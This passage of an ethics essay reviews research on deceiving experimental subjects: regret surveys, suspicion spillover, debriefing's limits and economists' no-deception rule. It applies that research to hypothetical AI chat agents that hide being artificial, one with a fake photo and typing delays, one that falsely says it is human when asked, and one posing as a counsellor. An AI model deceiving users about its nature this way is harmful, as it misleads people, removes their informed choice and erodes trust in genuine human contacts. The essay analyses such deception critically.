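The delay in telling subjects the truth changes what the 83% who were glad or very glad might have meant. Many of them answered soon after learning that they had not tortured anybody. A man who has believed for months that he had, and has just read that the learner was an actor, has good reason to be glad. That doesn't mean he was glad to have been deceived, or that he would have been glad a week earlier.

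Some of the others may not have been deceived. Perry points out that only about half of the subjects said they fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Milgram reported about three-quarters, because he also counted the 24% who had some doubts. Someone who doubted the shocks had less to resent. These answers are not very reliable either, because a subject who had gone to 450 volts could make himself feel better by deciding afterwards that he had never really believed in the shocks. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020) also raises methodological questions about the questionnaire data in general.

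There is also some evidence of lasting harm from this kind of experiment. Brannigan, reviewing Perry's book, says that Perry became interested in Milgram after hearing through acquaintances about an unpublished replication at La Trobe University in Melbourne in 1973 and 1974. Several of its approximately 200 subjects were still suffering decades later. If 1.3% of them had been sorry they took part, that would have been two or three people, so a very low rate of regret is compatible with several people being badly hurt.

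### Who asks, and who answers

The person asking subjects how they feel is usually the one who deceived them, or a colleague. In *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, a recent study of how bystanders respond to the warning signs of a sexual assault, nobody detected the deception until the researchers revealed it. The researchers report that every participant appeared to be okay after the debriefing. One participant told the interviewer, "Yeah, I am fine. It was interesting", and another congratulated the team on how discreet it had been. They may well have meant it, but a subject would need to be fairly upset to say anything else to a friendly researcher who has just explained why the work matters. Other studies offer even less evidence. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* records only "anecdotally" that no one expressed distress.

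In a study Taylor and Shepperd described in 1996, participants compared the feedback they had received and worked out that it was false. When the experimenter interviewed them afterwards, none admitted knowing this. If subjects won't admit that they detected a deception, some of them presumably won't admit that they resented it.

Subjects may also want to justify having taken part. People who have given up an evening to do something unpleasant would like to think it was for a good cause, and Milgram's report to his subjects explained the study's purpose along with its results. If this were the main reason they were glad, those who gave the most shocks might be the gladdest, because they would have the most to justify. But obedient and defiant subjects answered alike. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the defiant subjects had a different reason to feel satisfied.

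Most debriefed subjects are students, and many of them study psychology and have heard that experimenters play tricks. Hertwig and Ortmann suggest that those who don't resent deception may be the ones who see it as a normal part of experiments. Students also have little at stake compared with patients. *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients* reports how people with chronic pain rated two ways of receiving a placebo (a treatment with no active ingredient), either hidden from them or given openly. They rated each for three outcomes, on scales from 0 to 10 where higher is worse.

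| Outcome for the patient | How deceptive: hidden / open | Loss of trust: hidden / open | Effect on mood: hidden / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain improved | 5.4 / 3.5 | 5.6 / 3.2 | 4.9 / 3.4 |
| No change | 7.7 / 4.6 | 7.3 / 4.3 | 7.0 / 5.0 |
| Pain worsened | 8.1 / 5.3 | 7.7 / 4.8 | 7.8 / 5.9 |

These patients minded a great deal. Even when the hidden placebo worked, they rated their loss of trust at 5.6 out of 10. The same patients can't have had all three outcomes, so they were rating imagined situations, and people may overestimate how upset they would be. Still, the contrast with the student surveys is large. The patients' ratings also fit with the anger that one doctor, interviewed for *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, expected to feel on learning of such a deception.

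The outcome also affected how deceptive the hidden placebo seemed. Its deceptiveness rating was 5.4 when the pain improved and 8.1 when it got worse, although the concealment was the same. Because people's reports of feeling deceived partly reflect how things turned out, surveying only those with good outcomes could understate how deceived subjects feel overall.

### From "few resent it" to "few are wronged"

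If the surveys had none of these faults, and 98% of fully informed people sincerely said they didn't mind, would it follow that the deception had wronged at most 2% of them?

Baumrind thinks that deception can violate a subject's rights whatever she feels about it. *Brian Schrag's Commentary on "Do the Ends Justify the Means?"* develops a similar position and calls the opposing assumption "No harm, no moral foul". Schrag holds that we wrong people when we violate a moral principle in dealing with them. Harming them is one way to do this, and manipulating their choices is another. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Sissela Bok, someone who watches you through a keyhole wrongs you even if you never find out and so never resent it.

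An operator can't cite the lack of complaints about Agent B as evidence that it wrongs nobody, because its customers don't know there is anything to complain about. The same holds for anyone who never learns the truth. But debriefed subjects know everything and still don't object, so the example doesn't settle whether they were wronged.

The best reply to Baumrind starts with these subjects. The right not to be deceived exists to protect the subject, so her own informed opinion ought to count for a lot. If an adult knows all the facts and does not mind, it would be rather high-handed to tell her that she has suffered a serious wrong. Researchers can also avoid the effects of relief and self-justification by asking people who have not been deceived. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes a technique called "assumed consent", in which the investigator fully explains a planned study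 to potential participants who will not take part in it, to find out in advance what ill effects the deception might have. If almost all of them would agree to take part, the deception mostly deprives people of a choice they would have made the same way.

Schrag doubts that we can infer how any particular subject feels from such a survey, because people differ so much in what they find intrusive. This seems right, and it matters more as more people are involved. If 1.3% of Milgram's roughly 800 subjects were sorry they took part, that is about ten people. The same share of a million customers is 13,000, and the operator can't know in advance which ones they are.

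Schrag also argues that agreeing to be deceived doesn't remove the wrong, just as agreeing to be enslaved wouldn't make slavery acceptable. This goes too far, because a poker player who expects bluffs is not wronged by one. But the player agreed before the game began, while debriefed subjects are asked only afterwards, and Um holds that nobody can consent to a deception retrospectively. If a friend borrows your car without asking and you later say you don't mind, that makes it a small matter, but he still took it without permission and should have asked.

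If people don't resent having been deceived, that is decent evidence that the deception was not a serious wrong, provided they know the truth and someone independent asks them, but it is poor evidence that the deception was not wrong at all. "Would you have done anything differently if you had known?" would be a better question than "Are you glad you took part?" A person can answer yes to it without being angry, and her answer shows that the false belief changed what she chose to do.

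Another defence is that people constantly deceive one another without much objection. Clifford Nass, a professor of communication at Stanford, defended computers that simulate human responsiveness by saying that we spend a great deal of time teaching children to deceive, and "it's called being polite or social". *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* argues, however, that people usually justify everyday deception as benefiting the person deceived, as when someone praises an ugly scarf to spare the feelings of the aunt who knitted it. Agent B's typing delays may put a few customers at ease, but it is hard to believe that the operator added them for their benefit.

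Researchers usually can't claim to deceive subjects for the subjects' own good either, so they appeal to the value of the results. Herrera (2001), in *Ethics, Deception, and 'Those Milgram Experiments'*, asks critics not to set an impossibly high standard for such benefits, but accepts that the trade-off makes sense only if subjects and society gain something they could not have had without the deception. Defenders of deception cite evidence that subjects will tolerate it for the sake of research, but a shop has no comparable interest. Its customer would have got her refund just as quickly from an agent that said it was artificial.

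### Which agents people would resent

Some of the best clues come from deception between subjects rather than by experimenters. Hertwig and Ortmann describe a small set of studies in which people negotiated or played strategic games for money, and some players deceived others. Deceived players tended to distrust the other party and want less to do with them, and some gave up their own money to punish them. But players who had expected lies did not necessarily react badly to them.

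Together with the other evidence, this suggests that people resent a deception more when they did not expect it, when they had reason to trust the deceiver, when things turned out badly for them, and when the truth is itself bad news. Boynton and colleagues found that the deceiver's manner matters too. No single study varied all of these factors, and no participant was reacting to an AI agent, so what follows is a forecast.

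Agent A has few of these features as long as it does its job. Most customers who got their refunds would probably be as untroubled as the students in the surveys. A customer whose refund it wrongly refused might feel differently about not being told it was artificial, as the pain patients did about the placebo that failed.

Agent B would probably annoy more people, because the photograph and the typing delays prove that the operator set out to fool them. A customer who finds out about Agent A can put her mistake down to her own assumption.

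Agent C's case is most like the negotiation games, because the customer asked a direct question and got a false answer. People who ask usually have some suspicion, so she may have half expected this, which could make it less upsetting. But having asked probably makes it more upsetting, because asking was the one sensible step open to her and the agent used it to mislead her.

Agent D has almost every feature on the list. Its users trust it with private matters, they do not expect to be deceived in a place that offers support, and learning the truth takes away part of what they valued. Some are also in distress when they write, so more of them are likely to be among the few whose reactions the averages hide. Until they find out, though, they may well be the most satisfied of the four agents' users, and their answers to a questionnaire sent then would look a lot like those of Milgram's subjects.

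## Suspicion and later distrust

A person who doesn't resent one deception may still expect another, and the spillover that Kelman feared would begin with that expectation. Suppose a subject learns at a debriefing that her fellow participant was an actor. A month later she joins another laboratory's study, where the other participants are real and the experimenter says so. She doesn't believe him and plays as if they were actors. He will then report how she treats suspected actors as how she treats strangers.

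This spillover occurs only if the subject learns of the deception, takes it as a sign of what other experimenters do, and acts on her suspicion. Many people who suspect something carry on as if they didn't.

### Experiencing a deception and hearing about one

Hertwig and Ortmann distinguish first-hand experience of deception, which means taking part in a deceptive study and being debriefed, from second-hand experience, such as hearing about such a study in a lecture or from a friend. If only first-hand experience makes people suspicious, the damage is limited to former subjects and shrinks as deception becomes rarer. If second-hand experience is enough, a single famous experiment can also raise suspicion among people who have never taken part in a study.

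MacCoun and Kerr (1987) described a case of second-hand experience that arose by accident, when one of the six jurors in a mock jury study had a real epileptic seizure. Darley and Latané had faked a seizure in a classic 1968 experiment on whether bystanders help. Three of the other five jurors said, unprompted, that they had wondered whether this seizure was real. The only juror who went to help promptly had never taken a psychology course. Two of the others looked for hidden observers even as they joined in helping. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) add in their earlier review, *The Costs of Deception*, that one juror remembered reading about Milgram in a textbook.

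If this had been a study of helping, the researchers would have recorded suspicion as reluctance to help. But the more serious consequence was for the person having the seizure, who had deceived nobody. There were only five bystanders, and people also hesitate in emergencies for other reasons.

The systematic evidence on second-hand experience is thin and inconsistent. In 1971 Rubin and Moore found that students' suspicion correlated with the number of psychology courses they had taken, rather than with the number of deception experiments they remembered. Higbee (1978) found that students rated psychologists as less truthful at the end of a semester than at the start. But when Krupat and Garonzik questioned 255 psychology students in 1994, courses made no significant difference, while a single first-hand experience of deception was enough to make students expect more of it.

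Ortmann and Hertwig conclude there is little evidence of second-hand effects, and suggest this may be partly because psychologists have learned to avoid them by recruiting students who haven't heard much yet. In a 1989 survey of 242 American psychology departments, 93.4% recruited from introductory courses. In the late 1960s, only 41% and 34% of the studies in two large psychology journals had relied on such students. The figures aren't strictly comparable, and first-year students are also cheap and easy to recruit. Still, Hertwig and Ortmann offer the recruitment of new students as one reason why Kelman's prediction of ever-growing distrust didn't come true.

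### Three tests of whether suspicion matters

Defenders of deception had argued that suspicion has a negligible effect on results. Hertwig and Ortmann checked this claim against three groups of studies, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s.

The first group consists of 14 studies of conformity, meaning how readily people give in to group pressure. Researchers asked subjects after the experiment whether they had suspected anything, then compared those who had with those who hadn't. Suspicious subjects conformed less in 10 of the studies, usually by a medium to large margin, and the other four found no reliable difference. In one 1966 experiment, unsuspicious subjects scored 26% for conformity and suspicious subjects scored 12%.

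Someone who thinks the rest of the group are actors plausibly feels less pressure to agree with them. But nobody assigned these subjects to be suspicious, and independent-minded people may be more likely both to doubt an experimenter and to resist a group. If so, suspicion explains less of the gap than it seems to.

Conformity research offers the closest thing to confirmation of Kelman's fear. Ortmann and Hertwig describe a review by Stang (1976), in which about 10% of subjects reported suspicion until the mid-1960s, and between 40% and 60% did from 1967 to 1973. Over a similar period, the share of articles using deception in a leading social psychology journal rose from 16% in 1961 to 47% in 1971. The two increases may not be connected, and Stang also considered whether cover stories had got worse or the measures of suspicion had changed. Ortmann and Hertwig find those explanations less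 plausible.

The second group consists of eight studies of how subjects behaved when they had some warning. This deals with part of the problem in the first group, because the experimenter decides who gets the warning. Concrete warnings generally changed behaviour. In one study of aggression, subjects gave fewer shocks to a person who had frustrated them if an accomplice had told them that the weapons in the room were probably there to influence them. General warnings mostly had no effect. For example, telling people that a few experiments require deception didn't change how they played a game of cooperation.

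Finney's 1987 line-judging experiment included both kinds of warning. Subjects who heard nothing about deception made an average of 1.9 conforming judgments. Those told they "may be deceived" made 2.3, which was not a reliable difference, and those told they "will be deceived" made 4.1. This increase is odd, because suspicious subjects in the first group of studies conformed less. Perhaps Finney's subjects thought the experimenter wanted them to go along with the group. Researchers can't simply correct their results for suspicion, because it can raise or lower conformity.

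Finney also suggested that the vague warning had no effect because subjects already believed it. If so, this result isn't evidence that they trusted the experimenter.

The nine studies in the third group come closest to measuring spillover, since they compare people who have been through a deceptive or manipulative study with people who haven't. Their results were mixed. Brock and Becker (1966) put students through two experiments in a row and varied how much they revealed about the first. Half of the students who were told little or nothing complied with a request in the second experiment, compared with only 10% of those who were told everything, but this difference appeared only when the second experiment visibly resembled the first.

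Several other studies measured incidental learning, which is what people pick up without being asked to learn it. Someone who expects a trick should pay attention to everything and do better on a surprise test. Cook and Perrin (1971) found this improvement in subjects who had experienced deception but not in those who had only been told about it. Fillenbaum (1966) found a difference too small to be reliable in one experiment and a modest one in another, and concluded that many suspicious subjects still faithfully do as they are told.

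Subjects' past experience of deception may even have produced the reported "weapons effect", in which the mere sight of a gun makes people more aggressive. Page and Scheidt (1971) could reproduce it in only one of three experiments, and there only among subjects who had been in a deception study within the previous month. Researchers who defended the effect replied that experience of deception was more likely to hide it, so both sides agreed that past deception could distort the result.

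### Experiments since 2008

Most of the older studies deceived participants about the study's purpose. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter instead deceived people about who their partner was. They used a laboratory at Berkeley that normally promises people on its subject list that they won't be deceived.

The 261 subjects, mostly students, played a trust game. One player gets $20 and decides how much to send to a partner, the experimenters triple that amount, and the partner chooses how much to return. The instructions told all subjects that they would play every round with the same anonymous partner, chosen at random. This was true for 132 of them. The other 129 played against a computer program that Jamison and colleagues had built to imitate the people in three earlier sessions. While these subjects waited for their checks, the experimenters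 told them that they had been deceived and that their partner had been a computer. The program seems to have been convincing, since subjects paired with it sent about as much money as those paired with humans.

Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to a new study, with an extra $10 for coming. Those who returned played three games without any deception. In a dictator game, they divided $20 between themselves and a stranger. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each chose whether to cooperate or defect at the other's expense. In the third game, they made a series of choices between safer and riskier gambles.

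| Outcome | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Came back, everyone | 58% | 51% |
| Came back, women | 66% | 43% |
| Came back, men | 48% | 65% |
| Came back, if paid for the low-earning last round | 62% | 40% |
| Kept in the dictator game, out of $20 | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 65% | 68% |
| Chose inconsistently between gambles | 3% | 14% |

The overall difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. Deceived women came back much less often than other women, and this is the only difference in return rates that remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Deception also seemed to put off players who had been unlucky with money. Jamison and colleagues suggest that these players may have suspected a second trick, such as a program written to send them very little. Similarly, the pain patients thought a hidden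 placebo was more deceptive when it hadn't worked.

Jamison and colleagues had expected deceived subjects to give less and cooperate less, because they would suspect that their next partner was also a computer. On the whole, the subjects did neither. The clearest change was in the gambles, which involved no partner. Nine of the 65 deceived subjects switched back and forth in a way that makes no sense if they were trying to earn money, compared with two of the other 77. They may have stopped taking the experiment seriously. But 45% of the original subjects never returned, and the most distrustful may have been among them. The researchers showed the results to economists and psychologists, and each group thought the results confirmed its own view.

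*Much Ado About Deception* (Barrera and Simpson, 2012) describes two experiments, neither of which found that deception significantly affected the validity of later results. The first tested direct exposure to deception. The second tested indirect exposure, which bears on the fear that rumor alone is enough to affect later results. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) reports that Barrera and Simpson repeated the Berkeley experiment but lost only 8% of their subjects between sessions, and that the deceived subjects still behaved like the others. This makes it less likely that the Berkeley experiment missed large effects among the subjects who did not return.

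Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) looked for damage that deception in past research might already have done. According to the Psychonomic Society, they recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online subject pools and had them play money games without deceiving them. People who had been deceived before were no more likely to be suspicious, and suspicious people played no differently from the rest. The researchers calculated that, given the data, suspicion was over 30 times more likely to have had no effect than to have had one.

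But their method depends on people admitting to suspicion. Blackhart, Brown and colleagues (2012) found in *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* that participants are often unwilling to admit it, and that offering a reward and asking by computer helped only modestly. If some of the players classed as trusting were privately suspicious, the difference between the two groups would look smaller than it was.

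Rahwan and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with over 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 927 participants flipped a coin ten times and earned five cents for each winning flip they reported. In the second, 1,209 participants reported one roll of a die for up to 50 cents. Nobody could check the reports, so participants could cheat. The researchers told some participants the study's true purpose, gave some incomplete information, and told others a false purpose. In the second experiment, they also told a further group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns" to make them suspicious. That group did become suspicious, but cheated no more or less than the others.

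Workers who said that researchers had deceived them before were also no less honest than the rest. However, they were more suspicious, were 13 percentage points more likely to identify the study's stated purpose correctly, and spent nearly twice as long on the debriefing page. So their past experience had affected them, although the coin flips and dice alone did not show it.

Only 132 participants in the second experiment reported no experience of deception, and 31% of them expected that being deceived would make them lose trust in researchers. Like the pain patients' ratings, this is a forecast, and it may overstate the loss of trust. The experienced workers' answers may understate the harm of deception, because anyone who minded it enough to leave the website wasn't there to answer.

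### Why the older and newer findings differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A conformity experiment works only if the subject believes the other people's answers are sincere, and a surprise memory test works only if the subject doesn't expect it. Suspicion undermines both. But suspicion about a study's purpose doesn't change how much someone flipping a coin for five cents can gain by cheating. The dictator game is harder to explain this way, because a player who doubts that her partner exists has a good reason to keep the money. Jamison's deceived subjects could have reasoned like this, but overall they kept only 34 cents more than the others, which could be chance.

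Timing also matters. In some of the older experiments, a second researcher walked in right after the first study and asked the students to help with another. The deception was still fresh in their minds, and they had some reason to connect the two studies. The Berkeley subjects had three or four weeks to forget the deception, and their invitation carried a different researcher's name.

The newer studies are also generally larger, and their deceptions were mild. Small samples make surprising results more common, so some of the older effects may be smaller than they looked. But the newer studies often compare people who have been deceived with people who already suspect they might be. About nine in ten of Rahwan's second group of workers had encountered deception before, and most of the rest had presumably heard of it. Such a comparison can show no difference either because deception left trust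 intact or because participants already had little trust. In Rahwan's first experiment, only 17% reported any general suspicion, so trust had not disappeared there.

Most likely, being deceived makes some people more watchful, and this changes their behavior mainly when they suspect something specific that is relevant to the choice they are making. The evidence that trust generally collapses after one mild deception is weak.

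### Trust as a common good

Economists banned deception before this evidence was available. They argue that subjects' trust is a shared resource that any experimenter can damage. A researcher who deceives subjects gets the whole benefit, perhaps a cheaper design or a quicker publication, but shares the harm with everyone who later recruits the same people.

In a hypothetical example, ten laboratories share a subject pool. A deceptive design saves the laboratory that uses it $1,000, but the added suspicion costs each of the ten $200 in spoiled data. That laboratory gains $800, while the group as a whole loses $1,000. If all ten deceive, each saves $1,000 but loses $2,000. Even then, a laboratory that stops deceiving while the others continue ends up another $800 worse off.

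Hertwig and Ortmann add that the person who decides whether a deception is justified is usually the one who gains from it. Ethics boards tend to consider a study's ethics rather than its effects on other researchers. Honest researchers may suffer most, since they have less reason to ask their subjects about suspicion and so are less likely to notice it.

Some laboratories try to keep the distrust caused by deception from spreading. Berkeley moves deceived subjects to a separate list. COBE Lab's *No deception policy* (2020) lets researchers who must deceive participants use its rooms, provided they recruit those participants themselves and tell them that the laboratory's usual policy doesn't apply. Such rules work best if subjects know which laboratories prohibit deception, but a summary of the survey by Charness and colleagues, also titled *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, reports that students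 were largely unaware that economics laboratories have no-deception policies. A student who learns of deception in a psychology laboratory may therefore become suspicious of economics laboratories too.

The philosopher Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, accepts the argument for the sake of discussion and asks how widely it applies. Economists infer what people want from what they do, which requires knowing what their subjects believe. The inference fails when subjects doubt the instructions to an unknown degree. For example, if a player in a dictator game suspects that no one is on the other end, her small gift reveals little about her sense of fairness.

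The same reasoning applies even if the earlier experimenter didn't lie. If an experimenter lets subjects believe that all the players are human when some are simulated, subjects who find out have a reason to doubt the next experimenter, just as they would after a lie. Hersch concludes that economists are inconsistent when they ban false statements but publish studies that rely on misleading silence. The argument holds even if no one meant to mislead. Customers who find out that Agent A is artificial may likewise doubt the next chat partner, even though Agent A never claimed to be human. Its operator can therefore contribute to the common problem without making a false claim.

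The weak point is the premise that deception depletes the good. If Barrera and Simpson are right, the $200 in the example may be close to zero, and the ban gives up useful research for little in return. But Ortmann and Hertwig warned in 2002 that second-hand effects might appear if economists began deceiving their subjects, since economists don't recruit mainly from introductory classes. Until someone measures the harm better, the ban is a reasonable precaution, though not the proven necessity some economists think it is.

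### Confidence that a person is a person

The equivalent good for undisclosed agents is people's confidence that someone who seems to be a person is one. Human shop staff, crisis line volunteers and people who answer strangers' advertisements all rely on it. An operator who hides an agent among them also benefits from it, and people who lose that confidence may doubt that the next person they meet is human. A reveal may also lower trust in AI, which is a separate effect.

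People can be treated worse when they are mistaken for software. Jamison and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people cooperated more with a human than with a computer, and in which players gave less money when they suspected that no real person would receive it. Similarly, customers who take a human employee for a bot may be less patient or explain less about a complaint. The same mistake was much more serious in the case of the juror who had a seizure.

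Some loss of confidence is warranted. If a third of chat partners are artificial, a customer who doubts that hers is human is better informed than one who has no doubts. But she will also doubt the other two-thirds, who have no easy way to prove they are human.

The effect is likely to be larger among the public than in laboratories. Psychologists can replace wary subjects with next year's students, but the same members of the public will use chat windows for the rest of their lives. Chat windows also look much alike, and Brock and Becker found that suspicion carried over between similar situations. A news story about a company's hidden agents gives readers a concrete warning about a situation they will soon be in, and warnings of this kind changed behaviour in the older studies. Bad outcomes, such as a wrongly refused refund, may increase the effect further, as bad luck seems to have done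 for some of the Berkeley players.

Other differences should make the effect smaller. Unlike debriefed subjects, most customers of Agents A and B will never find out that they were deceived, so the deception won't make them suspicious. Unfortunately, this gives operators a reason to conceal their agents well. People may also confine their doubts to the setting where they were fooled. Hersch calls this narrow discounting, as opposed to distrusting everything that later researchers tell them, and leaves open which is more common. Epley and Huff's deceived subjects expected to be more suspicious but didn't think psychologists in general were less honest, which suggests the narrower kind. A customer might then doubt every shop's chat window and still trust a friend's messages. Finally, much of what people do in a chat window, such as typing in an order number, doesn't depend on who is there,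 so even suspicious customers will still do it.

Where people already expect to be deceived, one more deception does less damage. The economist Alvin Roth made this point about psychology, where students would still learn about famous deceptions in class even if researchers stopped deceiving anyone. The same would be true of undisclosed agents, so the first operators to use them would do more damage than those who came after people had grown suspicious. The later operators could truthfully say they had changed very little, but only because earlier operators had already destroyed people's trust.

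The four agents probably contribute to later distrust in different ways. Agent A's customers have little at stake and rarely learn the truth, though there may be millions of them. Agent D has fewer users, but some of them badly need a real counsellor and may hesitate to write to one after learning that no person read their messages. Agent C makes it less useful to ask, which is the simplest way to settle doubt, because after a few well-publicised cases like this one, a human employee who truthfully says "yes, I'm a person" will sound just like an agent that is lying.

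## What telling people afterwards repairs and what it leaves

An operator who has concealed that an agent is artificial can still tell people later, as experimenters do in a debriefing. The deception would matter much less if the debriefing put everything right, but a subject may go on believing what the experimenter has retracted, or accept the truth and still feel bad. She may also have closed the browser before the explanation appeared, and even the best explanation comes after she has taken part.

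### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave students an unfamiliar task and told them that they had done well or badly. The experimenters had fixed this feedback in advance, at random, and afterwards they explained this thoroughly. After this explanation, students who had been told they succeeded still thought more highly of their own ability than those who had been told they failed. The two experiments involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female.

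In the second experiment, other students watched a person receive the feedback and overheard the debriefing. They also kept their first impression of the person's ability, so protecting one's self-image can't fully explain the effect.

A common explanation is that people look for reasons to believe what they are told. A student who hears that she failed a test of social perception might remember several times she misjudged somebody. Those memories may be accurate, and they remain when the experimenter withdraws the score. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave subjects two case studies suggesting that people who take risks make either better or worse firefighters, and asked some of them to write down why. The subjects still held these beliefs after the experimenters revealed that the case studies were fictitious, and writing an explanation seems to have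 strengthened them.

Ross and colleagues called the ordinary procedure, in which subjects learn that their result was false, an outcome debriefing. They also tried a process debriefing, in which the experimenters described how such impressions persist, and this generally removed subjects' false beliefs about themselves. It probably works better because subjects learn to be wary of both the score and the reasons they have since thought of for believing it. After an outcome debriefing, they have no particular cause to reconsider a true memory of misjudging someone.

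McFarland, Cheam and Buehler tested a simpler improvement in 2007. Their subjects tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social perceptiveness, and received invented scores. A subject who learns only that her score was false may still guess at her real score, using the false one as a starting point. The researchers therefore also told some subjects that the test itself was fake. This revised outcome debriefing removed more of the false scores' effect than the standard debriefing did.

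### Naming the false detail

In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) studied false details in memory by showing students a short video in which a thief steals a wallet. Some students then answered questions that mentioned a stolen camera and a woman's red jacket, although the jacket was gray. In the first experiment, with 373 students, the researchers told the misled students that they had received misinformation and why. Five days later, 63% of those who had accepted the camera and 75% of those who had accepted the red jacket still gave those answers.

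The second experiment, with 439 students, compared this typical debriefing with no debriefing and with an enhanced one. In the enhanced version, the researchers explained how memory errors happen, assured students that these errors are normal, and named the camera as a false detail, but deliberately did not mention the jacket. The table shows the share of students who accepted a false detail at first and repeated it about eight days later.

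| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named as false) | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Stolen camera (named as false in the enhanced version) | 76% | 65% | 18% |

The correlation between hearing about the camera and later reporting it was 0.38 without a debriefing, 0.31 after the typical one and 0.04 after the enhanced one. The explanation of memory errors apparently did not help with the jacket. This casts doubt on me-too versions of process debriefing, since a general explanation of people's errors seems to help only if they know which of their beliefs it applies to. Greenspan and Loftus did not test naming the camera without the explanation, so naming it may have been enough. The groups were fairly small, with about 70 misled students for each kind of debriefing.

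In this experiment, corrections that repeated the falsehood worked far better than corrections that left it out. Some psychologists have worried that repeating a falsehood to correct it makes it more familiar and so harder to correct.

The students' opinions were a poor guide to which debriefing had worked. They gave the typical and enhanced versions the same average rating, 4.4 out of 5, for how well they explained what had happened. An operator who asks customers whether a late notice was clear may therefore get high ratings even if the notice corrected none of their false beliefs.

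Debriefed people can also do well in the long run. In *Fool me twice*, Murphy and colleagues (2020) found no lasting harm in 630 people six months after showing them fabricated political news stories. The experience also seems to have made them less likely to fall for other fake stories. The comparison group was 474 new recruits who had not seen the stories before, so ordinary forgetting may explain part of the result.

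### Feelings that outlast the correction

Feelings can persist even after a person has accepted a correction. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) describes studies in which Sherman and Kim gave people pleasant or unpleasant meanings for Chinese characters, then told them that the real meanings were neutral. People remembered the correct meanings but still preferred the characters they had first learned as pleasant.

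When a deception is more personal, more of its effect remains after debriefing. In the six studies in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, Miketta and Friese (2019) gave people false feedback about either their intelligence or their attractiveness and likability. They debriefed everyone thoroughly, in writing or in person, and also had some participants write a self-affirming essay. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* reports their two later studies of the ball-tossing game, in which the other players were a computer script.

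The table shows average effects in standard deviations. The false feedback figures come from four experiments in Miketta's thesis, an earlier version of the 2019 work.

| Comparison | False feedback: well-being | Left out of the game: negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the debriefing | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Harm remaining after the debriefing | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Improvement compared with no debriefing | 0.22 | 0.25 (could be chance) |

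The rows come from separate comparisons, so one can't simply be subtracted from another. If well-being follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.65 means that about 74% of people who got no bad news felt better than the average person who did. After the written debriefing, the figure was still about 71%. A long personal debriefing, which Miketta and Friese tried in their sixth study, worked best. Even so, they found emotional effects in follow-ups that lasted two weeks or more.

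A bad mood takes a while to lift, so a fair test of a debriefing also measures how people feel hours later. In the second ball-tossing study, the players who had been left out were still thinking about it more, and feeling worse about it, when they answered a questionnaire a median of 11 hours later, though only 57% of participants answered. In the thesis, the difference at follow-up was one standard deviation, but that questionnaire also included questions about how much people liked the experimenter and the study, so some of what it measured was probably annoyance at having been deceived.

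Zadro and colleagues found that being left out of the ball game can hurt about as much when players know from the start that they are playing with a computer. If the distress never depended on believing that the other players were real, telling players the truth afterwards could hardly remove it. Some of the comfort that Agent D's user felt might also remain after the user learned the truth, although these experiments tested only distress.

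Giving people a use for what they have learned may help. *Debriefing in Deceptive Research* describes an extended debriefing that taught participants to recognise and deal with the kind of deception they had just been through. These participants ended the study in a better mood, and with a better opinion of research, than those who got the standard debriefing.

### People the explanation never reaches

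A debriefing can only help people who receive it. *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 346 papers whose authors had exposed people to false claims that could affect their beliefs about the real world. Fewer than 30% of the papers mentioned any debriefing, and almost none of the authors had checked whether it worked. The true share of debriefed studies is probably higher, because researchers often debrief people without reporting it.

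A further problem with online studies is that participants can leave at any moment by closing the window. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* examined 42 published online studies that used deception. Fourteen reported a debriefing, generally at the end of the task or survey, and none reported any safeguard for people who left before then. Just over half of the authors replied when asked about this, and all who did confirmed that people who dropped out had never been debriefed.

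A good explanation can lose much of its benefit if some people never see it. Suppose that 100 people have accepted a false detail and that 70 of them stay long enough to read a notice naming it. At the rates in Greenspan and Loftus's camera figures, about 13 of those 70 would still believe the detail a week later, as would about 23 of the 30 who left early. The total of 36 is about twice what it would be if everyone had read the notice.

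A shop's customers are much like people who drop out of a study, since most will close the chat window as soon as they have their refund. The suggested remedies for online research include a "leave the study" button, a page that opens automatically when someone closes the window, and contact details that researchers store separately from the answers. Contact details are the most reliable of these, and a shop has less excuse than a researcher for failing to reach a customer because it usually has her email address already.

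Agent D's operator may have no address for a user, because people often want to be anonymous when they write about a divorce. Asking for one so that the operator can later disclose that the agent was artificial would take away some of that privacy. Telling an intermediary is not enough. After researchers told the moderators of a Reddit forum that they had run undisclosed AI accounts there, somebody still had to tell the users.

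### Why nobody can agree afterwards

Um argues that deception is irreversible, so telling people afterwards would not undo it even if the operator reached everyone, corrected every false belief and relieved all the distress. Someone who learns the truth after a study can understand, forgive or tolerate what happened, but she can no longer accept or decline the invitation to take part. If she would have declined, explaining the deception afterwards does not give her back the chance to refuse.

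Um is just as doubtful about the usual ways of making amends. Paying people extra for having been deceived may insult them further by suggesting that money can make up for a wrong. Thanking them is like a thief thanking the victim. An apology the researcher planned from the start is insincere, since he would evidently do the same again.

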